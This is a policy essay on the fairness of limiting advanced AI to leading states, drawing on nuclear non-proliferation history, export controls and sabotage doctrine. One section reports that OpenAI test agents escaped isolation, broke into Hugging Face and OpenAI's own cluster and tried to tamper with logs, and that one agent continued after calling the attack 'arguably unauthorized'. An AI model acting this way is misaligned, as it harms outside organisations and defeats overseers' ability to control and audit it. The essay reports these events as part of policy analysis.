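If a government wants to combine these opinions into one number, the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose half the experts put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and half at 0.1 per cent. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean, which stops the largest estimates from dominating, is about 1.4 per cent. A restriction that removed a fifth of the danger would therefore lower the risk by 2 percentage points using the ordinary average, or 0.3 using the geometric mean. With modest growth from AI and a five-year lag, the break-even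 reduction was about 0.5 percentage points, so the restriction would be worthwhile only if the government used the ordinary average.

An excluded state does not have to accept the average that favours restriction, but it cannot treat disagreement as a reason to assume there is no danger. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it might collapse, few people would drive across it while the engineers argued, at least if they had another route.

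### Restrictions the evidence can support

Among the possible catastrophes from AI, hacking has the strongest evidence, but that evidence concerns one particular ability. It supports withholding a model's strongest cyber functions from unvetted people, guarding its weights against theft, and giving defenders access first. It does not support denying Nigerian accountants the rest of the model, and it gives no reason to prefer an American hospital to a Nigerian one when deciding which defenders to vet.

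These measures mainly give defenders more time. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government could try to lengthen the delay by stopping developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. That would also take away models that health ministries adapt to local languages, so the government would need evidence that defenders could use the extra months to prevent serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a few months help little unless somebody uses them to repair software. Countries without early access will have the least chance to do so, and they will face the same attackers when the delay ends.

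In biology, the evidence supports safeguards on a narrow range of questions, identity checks for researchers who need full answers, and regular trials like Hong's with newer models and more skilled participants. Governments can also screen orders for synthetic DNA, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend because it helps whether or not a terrorist has used AI. These measures would have almost no effect on an honest farmer or programmer, so they do not need much proof. The same evidence could not justify a limit on training compute that applied equally to models for medicine and for crop forecasting. If a trial in 2027 found that novices with AI completed the core tasks five times as often, the case for keeping the weights of such models private would be much stronger.

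Loss of control would do the most harm, and the evidence for it is the least direct. The UK AI Security Institute found in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The laboratories' own agents have also attacked real systems. These findings show that a model may do dangerous things its developers did not want. They do not show that one could escape permanently or kill everyone, but people who believe in that larger danger would have predicted smaller warnings like these.

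The evidence is enough to support duties on the few companies that build the most advanced AI models, including secure testing, outside inspection and a halt when a model fails an agreed test. A government can require much of this at home. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that domestic regulation is both harder and more urgent than international frameworks. An agreement among states to stop training above some level also seems defensible if it covers the leading developers and names the findings that would trigger the halt.

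An immediate and indefinite ban on more capable models needs more than this. It depends on judgements like Hinton's, which might be right but which Senegal's government, for example, has no way to check. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent will still reasonably think a ban is worth the losses it causes. To ask Senegal to bear those losses, they would have to give its government a reason to believe the 20 per cent estimate, or pay it enough to accept the ban without believing it.

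## Whether the danger justifies exempting the states that already lead

Senegal's government could also ask why a restriction should begin with Senegal rather than with the companies in California that are trying to build a superintelligence. But if the danger comes from how people use AI once it exists, keeping the number of suppliers small might make everyone safer, even if all the suppliers are American or Chinese.

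### Whose actions would cause the catastrophe

A nuclear catastrophe would almost certainly start with a weapon that a government already owned, set off either deliberately or by accident. In the United States, the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree. In either case, as Nye argues, each new owner adds to the danger, so limiting their number makes sense, though it does nothing about the arsenals that remain.

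An AI catastrophe might start with a user, a government or the developer.

Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies to presidents, because one person's decision can affect millions of people. But she adds that the harm from a released model comes later, when somebody else uses it maliciously. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs only one supplier whose safeguards fail. If each supplier's safeguards had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 27 per cent with three suppliers and 65 per cent with ten. Fewer suppliers would therefore mean less misuse, other things being equal, but it doesn't follow that the remaining suppliers should be today's leaders. A large American company has far more customers than a new Brazilian one, so more people could exploit a gap in its safeguards. Limiting the market to three suppliers also helps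 little if one of them publishes its model's weights.

Deliberate use by a state is the AI danger most like that of nuclear weapons. If fewer governments had the most powerful AI, fewer could use it to attack their neighbours' power grids or armies. But a rule that let only the United States and China keep it would protect Kenya from Iran, not from the United States or China. It might even make those two bolder, since no other state could retaliate in kind. The danger to an excluded state therefore depends on which states keep the technology as well as how many.

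Anyone training or testing an AI system capable of great damage can lose control of it, even without a malicious user or an aggressive government. Developers at the frontier will be the first to have such a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two leading developers has a 3 per cent chance of losing control catastrophically, and each of twenty others, working with weaker systems, has a 0.1 per cent chance. The total risk is 7.8 per cent. Excluding all twenty followers lowers it to 5.9 per cent, while stopping the two leaders lowers it to 2.0 per cent.

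A rule that exempts the leading states may not reduce the danger those states create. An extreme case is the danger some physicists worried about in 1945, that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Only the United States was about to test a bomb, so a ban on tests by every other country would have left the entire danger in place.

Stopping only the leaders would not work for long either, because the twenty followers would eventually build systems as capable as those the leaders had abandoned, and presumably as dangerous. If development is the danger, a restriction has to apply to the leaders first and to everyone else before they catch up, which makes it a universal ban.

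### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

The best evidence that leading developers create this kind of risk is an attack that OpenAI's models carried out without anyone ordering it. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had relaxed some safeguards for the tests but meant to isolate the agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both barriers. They exchanged messages on an improvised message board, found login details that others had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters.

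The agents were looking for a way to pass their test. Most of them already had the answer, and the break-in did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then gave a reason to carry on.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were on the board and that they tried to tamper with logs. METR's report of the same title (2026) says that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. The investigation was more outside scrutiny than most companies would accept, but OpenAI still chose what to publish about its own failure. Forlini (2026),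 in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what the company had not yet disclosed.

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that caused most of the damage. Export controls, identity checks and limits on who may use a model could not have prevented the attack, because the model had no customers. A two-tier rule that exempted American laboratories would not have changed this test.

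OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how much this mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were responsible.

Countries that take no part in the tests are also at risk. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models breached other organisations during evaluations, so the problem is not limited to one company.

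OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". No one died, but the attack shows that a rich and experienced developer can lose control of its systems for days without noticing. A newcomer with an equally capable model would probably do worse. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. As they do, the case for restricting only the leaders and the case for exempting them both get weaker.

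Alexandr Wang, who helped write the strategy for keeping AI from terrorists and pariah states, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". Most of the researchers on that path work for companies like Meta in the leading states.

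### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered to give up that monopoly. Its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international body would control the raw materials for nuclear energy and be the only one allowed to do dangerous nuclear work. Eventually no state, including the United States, would have had bombs of its own.

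Under the Baruch Plan, other states would have had to accept controls on their mines and factories and give up any bomb project. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only once those controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no government should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks first, then setting up a system of control. Neither side accepted the other's sequence, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

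Both sides had reason to be suspicious. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its industry to foreigners while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States could not have known, if it disarmed first, whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was. Hatz reports that sovereignty concerns, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics also weakened support for the plan. According to one study in her review, rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

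A ban meant to bind every state equally can still allow the leading states more than the others until it takes full effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same structure, and the inequality it promised to end persists. Anyone who proposes a universal ban on advanced AI has to say what the leading states will give up and when, and whether the other states must accept limits first.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

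The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published the text of such a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, they set limits well below the largest models of the time:

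- Training that uses less than 10²² FLOP needs no approval.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and developers may use only listed methods.
- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal for everyone.

A new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would take four times the limit of 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a cheat who stayed below that size would have to run the chips continuously for two years to reach the limit.

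The draft also bans research into better ways of training general models. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about fifteen months developers could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit, and ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the halt last.

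These duties fall most heavily on the leading states. American and Chinese companies would have to stop their largest projects, tell inspectors where their chips are and let governments interview their researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. Senegal would give up a chance it was unlikely to use this decade, and could keep using existing models and narrow systems, such as those that drive cars. Like everyone else, it would also lose the benefits of further progress.

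The draft exempts nobody because Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think superintelligence would be deadly whoever built it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence would have to stop everyone from building it.

The draft is less equal in two other ways. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the coalition's Executive Council. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement, and the council could take new steps only if both agreed. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement cannot work without these two, that a small council can act faster, and that other powerful states might join it later. India could reply that the two states that did most to create the danger would decide when it was over.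 That complaint would be reasonable, though milder than India's complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the council's members would be under the same training limits as everyone else.

A halt would also be unequal because it would preserve the lead of the countries that are already ahead. Models trained before the halt could stay in use, and the best of them are American or Chinese. A company in California could go on selling a model that no company in São Paulo would be allowed to match. The leaders could reduce this advantage by letting everyone in the coalition use the existing models on equal terms. The draft mentions access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join, but the leaders could later withdraw it, and a country that gives up the right to build needs a firmer guarantee.

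### Reasons to let the leaders continue

The case for a two-tier rule is that two competitors can slow down more easily than ten. Fewer governments have to agree, each has fewer rivals to watch, and a leader who is comfortably ahead can spend time on safety without losing the lead. In one model of technology races that Hatz describes, races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Spending more money on safety can also increase the risk in this model, because developers feel able to deploy immature systems sooner. A developer with a lead may use the extra time to go faster rather than to be careful.

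Excluding Brazil does nothing to widen the gap between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Excluding everyone else could therefore be very useful for protecting a joint slowdown by the two leaders, but only if they actually slow down.

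The supplier argument also depends on how the leaders behave. Three careful companies that served the whole world could be safer than thirty careless ones, and a hospital in Lagos would still have a good model. This assumes that the three keep their safeguards while competing for customers, protect their model weights, and continue to serve Lagos even when their governments would prefer them to stop. Even then, the argument supports limits on who may supply dangerous functions, but it does not justify letting the three train ever more capable systems, which is what creates the danger of losing control.

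Leading states may also need advanced AI for defence. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The argument has some merit, since defenders can use frontier models too. If one state secretly kept training larger models during a halt, the states that had stopped might be unable to protect themselves.

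Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers may have the new abilities before defenders have fixed every weakness. They could add that under their halt defenders would keep today's models, while attackers would get nothing better unless somebody cheated. The defence argument is therefore strongest when inspections are weak.

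The argument for exempting the leading AI states has the same problem as the nuclear powers' appeal to deterrence. If the United States needs frontier AI to defend itself against Chinese models, Japan and Brazil need it too. An American official can avoid that conclusion only by promising to protect them, which means sharing defensive tools early and with more than a few chosen institutions.

### What the leaders have agreed so far

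Talks between the United States and China give some idea of how much restraint to expect. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to United Daily News. Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before travelling to Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also wanted the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models.

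Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency (cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

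None of this limits what either country may build. The military understanding covers deliberate use by states, so it would not have affected a test like OpenAI's. The incident channel is more relevant, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into another country's systems would be a likely reason to use it. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for sharing them. Even with a good channel, governments could share only what the developer knew. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing until 20 July, four days after the company had itself announced the attack.

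The channel is still worth having and may be a first step. Arms control has often begun with small confidence-building measures, and Scher and colleagues propose reaching their own agreement in stages, starting with transparency. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump told the summit audience in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good", and he opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

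Companies have shown more restraint. After the July attack, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, locked away the model responsible and promised stricter isolation for future tests. These were serious steps for a company with rivals close behind. But OpenAI chose them on its own and can reverse them the same way, so Senegal can't rely on them. A law would be more reliable. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants the United States to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, which would at least begin the restriction where most of the danger is.

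### Choosing between a two-tier rule and a universal ban

Excluded states would not necessarily be better off under a universal ban than under a two-tier rule that exempts the leaders, even though the ban is fairer. A Brazilian hospital that could buy access would get better models each year under the two-tier rule, but not under the ban. If the main danger were misuse, Brazil might sensibly prefer the two-tier rule, provided that its access was secure. The more the danger comes from development, the worse that bargain gets, because Brazil would be sharing the risk the leaders create in return for services they could cut off.

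Misuse and loss of control can have different rules. To prevent misuse, governments could hold every supplier to the same standard of safeguards and vetting, wherever it is based. To prevent loss of control, the limit on training more capable general systems should be the same for everyone, and should apply to the leading states from the first day. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely will see no need for such a limit, but then they can't use that danger as a reason to stop Brazil from training these systems either.

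A short exemption might be defensible, for example while the leaders finish tests that others need or inspectors learn to verify a halt. The leaders would have to accept inspection before they asked anyone else to, and agree in advance what finding would make them stop. In 1946, by contrast, the United States wanted everyone else's controls in place before it gave up its bombs. American and Chinese companies now have most of the chips and the most capable models, so inspectors would have to start with them anyway.

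If the leading states refuse to accept a training limit, Brazil could offer to stay below one only for as long as they stay below it too. That offer would be fair and perhaps useful as a threat, but it would not make a Brazilian race to the frontier safe.

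## Consent to the restriction and force against those who refuse

If Brazil promises to stay below a limit on AI training, it has less reason to complain when the limit later puts it at a disadvantage. The same limit needs a stronger justification if other states impose it without Brazil's consent. Agreement lets each government judge for itself whether the extra safety is worth what it gives up. It also makes enforcement fairer, because a state that cheats is breaking a promise it made.

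Restricting a state can sometimes be justified without its agreement, as the case against an Egyptian bomb showed. But the danger is then the only justification, and the evidence of danger is much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons.

### How freely states joined the NPT

Nearly every state has joined the NPT, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice with one day left to run, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving. The other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

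Governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty under different amounts of pressure. Mexico did not want a bomb and had little to fear from refusing. South Korea ratified in 1975, when it depended on American troops and the United States was pressing it to give up plans for a French reprocessing plant. Ukraine joined in 1994, when it was short of money and needed Western support. An agreement signed under this kind of pressure can still be binding, just as a lease binds a tenant who signed it because they needed somewhere to live. But the signature is poor evidence that the government thought the terms were fair.

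Arab members accepted the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 as part of a deal that included a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No such zone exists, which helps explain the Egyptian complaint about promises that never materialised. States without nuclear weapons also gave up their best bargaining tool when they made the treaty permanent, because they could no longer threaten to extend it for only a few years at a time. Any state deciding whether to accept a permanent limit on AI in return for promises should consider this loss and the unkept promises.

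Governments also bind their successors. The Shah's government ratified the NPT in 1970, nine years before the revolution that created the Islamic Republic. Iran has not used its right to withdraw, which is the best sign that it still consents, but a government that expects to be bombed for giving the required three months' notice is hardly free to leave.

### A rule that Latin American states wrote themselves

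The Treaty of Tlatelolco is a better example of states binding themselves. Over 20 countries signed it at first (Anduiza, 2026, *Latin America's Long Game*). No member may have nuclear weapons, so no member has to accept a neighbour's exemption. In a separate protocol, the five nuclear-weapon states promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

The treaty also let cautious states make their consent conditional. It would bind a state only after every country in the region had ratified it and the outside powers had joined the protocols, unless the state waived these conditions. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, and both kept the conditions until 1994. By then Argentina and Brazil had set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Ratification required very little of Brazil for 26 years, and when the treaty took full effect for Brazil, it had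 good reason to believe that its neighbours would keep their promises.

Latin American states could not protect themselves from AI in the same way, because hardly any of the danger comes from their own laboratories. But they could agree on safeguards and inspections for large data centres, and ask the suppliers of chips and models for guaranteed access in return. Twenty countries bargaining together would probably get better terms than Chile would by itself.

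### American chip controls

No treaty limits who may have frontier AI. The restrictions in force are mostly American export rules, and other countries had no vote on them. The first major controls, issued on 7 October 2022, applied to advanced chips, computers and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the controls are part of an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models, for both civilian and military purposes. The NPT, by contrast, promises its members the civilian uses of nuclear technology.

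In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled some model weights. It would have placed few limits on eighteen allies but capped chip imports by most other countries, including Brazil, India and Poland. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries that accepted safety and security measures.

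This rule was probably the closest the United States has come to offering an AI version of the NPT's bargain. But it was a regulation, so the government could withdraw it. In May 2025, after companies and partner countries protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government began in January 2026 to consider licences to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the November rule added Brazil, Malaysia and a few others to the about 40 countries that already needed licences.

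A Malaysian company planning a data centre therefore learned in January 2025 that it would face a cap, in May that it would not, and in November 2026 that its suppliers would need a licence. A qualifying American-owned competitor nearby is exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The stated reason for the rule is the risk that chips will end up in China, which is a real problem, but Malaysia did not agree to the rule or the exemption. Its companies can send comments to Washington until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The protests of 2025 suggest that complaining can work, but Malaysia still has no vote on the rule.

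### Atoms for Peace and leased knowledge

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, compares these terms with President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, under which the United States offered other countries reactors, medical isotopes and training. The essay argues that the United States also kept the power to decide who could have them, so that expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". It argues that countries now get a similar lease when Washington invites them to build "sovereign AI" on American chips and models.

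Some of the essay's facts are wrong. Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, not in April, when he gave a well-known speech on the cost of armaments. He proposed an international agency to hold and distribute nuclear material, which led to the IAEA, although the United States also made many deals of its own. The essay dates the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip to April 2026 and says that Washington then cleared the same chip for China with a 25 per cent tax. The H20 was restricted in April 2025, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy in January 2026, it named the more powerful H200. American policy did reverse, though, so these mistakes only slightly weaken the complaint that nobody can plan around it.

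The essay cites two American laws, the Symington and Pressler amendments, but these mainly cut off aid and arms. A better example is from 1976, when Canada stopped supplying fuel and spare parts for the reactor it had built in Karachi because Pakistan would not accept stricter safeguards. Canada wanted them because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves and kept the Karachi reactor running.

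Canada could withhold spare parts, but it could not take back what the engineers had learned. "Leased" describes AI better. A hospital that uses an American model over the internet learns little about how the model works and loses access as soon as the supplier closes the account, as happened to users of Claude in June 2026. A Pakistani university that runs an open-weight model on its own chips is much closer to owning the model.

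A second supplier also makes it easier to refuse the first one's terms. The essay reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members, and promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. China's terms may be no more generous, but Pakistan can bargain better if it has two suppliers.

Some scholars would turn the American offer into a standing agreement. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly deny chips to states that stayed out. States would at least know the terms before joining. But a state that joined mainly to avoid losing its chips would have consented about as freely as South Korea did in 1975.

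### When refusing to sell becomes obstruction

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is a natural reply to the Pakistani complaint, because American companies designed the chips, and designing something useful does not oblige anyone to sell it to a rival's army.

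The reply is less convincing when there is only one seller and the buyer's need is urgent. The only pharmacist in a remote town should not refuse insulin to a man he dislikes. Few countries need frontier chips that urgently, but a clinic that wants a handful to read X-rays has a better claim than a company that wants 50,000.

A useful way to tell refusal from obstruction is to compare the other state's position with what it would be if the seller did not exist. Without the United States, China would have no American chips, so a US refusal to sell them leaves China no worse off than it would be in that case. But a Malaysian company could still rent computers to a Chinese one, so American officials who stop the rental are interfering in a trade between two other parties.

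Under the November rule, a foreign data centre that already has its chips may need American authorisation if it starts renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, as the National Law Review explains. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had previously advised that these controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill in Congress to give them authority over it.

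A seller can set conditions on a sale, and the buyer can accept them or go elsewhere. New conditions on chips that a buyer has already paid for are harder to defend. Controls on chip-making equipment are a harder case. American companies may refuse to sell their own machines, but the US government has also pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales by ASML, which makes the most advanced ones. Those restrictions obstruct China's efforts to make its own chips.

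Governments are right to obstruct the trade in centrifuges. But stopping other people's trade needs the same justification as any other restriction, including good evidence of danger and a rule no wider than the danger requires, whereas a country needs much less reason to refuse to export its own products.

### Bombing nuclear sites

Export controls usually slow a programme down, and some governments have tried to stop one by bombing it. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, because Iraq was its enemy and could use the reactor to make plutonium. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had never joined the treaty.

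Israel delayed one route to an Iraqi bomb, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered and dismantled it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept that it may strike to stop an enemy from acquiring a weapon it might use years later.

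Critics of the 2025 strikes on Iran said that the country had no bomb, that American intelligence agencies did not think it had decided to build one, and that talks were continuing. Defenders replied that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, that the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and that it had supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israel. They also argued that it would be too late to act once Iran had a bomb.

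The last point is serious, because a nuclear missile gives much less warning than an army gathering at a border. But this reasoning would allow many wars. The Soviet Union could have used it to justify bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, and India to justify bombing Pakistan's in the 1980s.

The strikes also did not settle the matter. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after nuclear talks in Geneva that both sides had agreed to continue, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. If that account is right, the attack is difficult to call a last resort. In October, negotiators were still arguing about Iran's enriched uranium.

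### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed keeping AI from terrorists, also argues that if one powerful state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would probably try to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly interfering with a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre. If every state expected this, none would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

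The name MAIM is a little misleading, because mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM would stop a rival before it had the weapon. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) itself compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

They justify it as self-defence. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm all the others, and nobody could rely on its promise not to. They therefore regard trying to gain such power as coercive in itself, and the threat of sabotage as a "proportionate and justifiable response". They add that a project in which AI systems design their own successors with little supervision might escape everyone's control, which would endanger even the developer's allies.

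If they are right about the danger, this is a strong argument. Kenyans would have as much reason as Chinese generals to want somebody to stop a reckless laboratory in California. But self-defence justifies force only when nothing less violent would work, and a government would first have to know what the laboratory was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research as grounds for disruption, but from outside, a building where AI does the research looks much like one where people do it with AI's help. OpenAI took days to realise what its own agents had done, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than OpenAI.

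In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections, agreed warning steps and constant communication. That is a reasonable answer about policy, but it does not excuse a government that bombs the wrong building. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as officials grasp what is at stake, but this prediction does not show that people should accept sabotage.

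Covert sabotage is much easier to justify than bombing. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz without any reported deaths. A similar attack on a training run might waste a few months of work and hurt nobody. But unlike a broken centrifuge, a secretly damaged general model could end up in use elsewhere, for example advising doctors.

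### An enrichment plant and a data centre full of hospital records

Once two states are fighting, the laws of war apply to both, whoever started it. The rule of distinction allows them to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids them from causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

Proportionality is fairly easy to assess for an enrichment plant such as Natanz. Its centrifuges only enrich uranium, and Iranian civilians hardly depend on them, since Russia supplies the fuel for the country's only nuclear power station. Bombing the plant can kill workers and release toxic gas, a serious danger locally, but it does not cut off Tehran's electricity. Whether the plant is a military objective depends on how closely it is connected to a weapon, and the hardest question is still whether bombing it was necessary.

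Data centres are much more difficult. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an attack in Bahrain damaged a third. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Iran had some reason to think such places mattered to its enemies. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) reports claims that AI had helped American forces find and prioritise about 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours.

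Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a building legally becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building must be serving the military or almost certain to do so. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had attacked the sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before attacking.

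Nobody has published evidence that any army was using these data centres. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the attacks likely war crimes, while Just Security says the public facts are not enough for a definite verdict.

Suppose a data centre serves an army but also holds hospital records and runs a bank's systems. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count the loss of its civilian servers against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must count that loss and look for a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths or injuries from hospitals losing critical services. Being unable to check a bank balance does not count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

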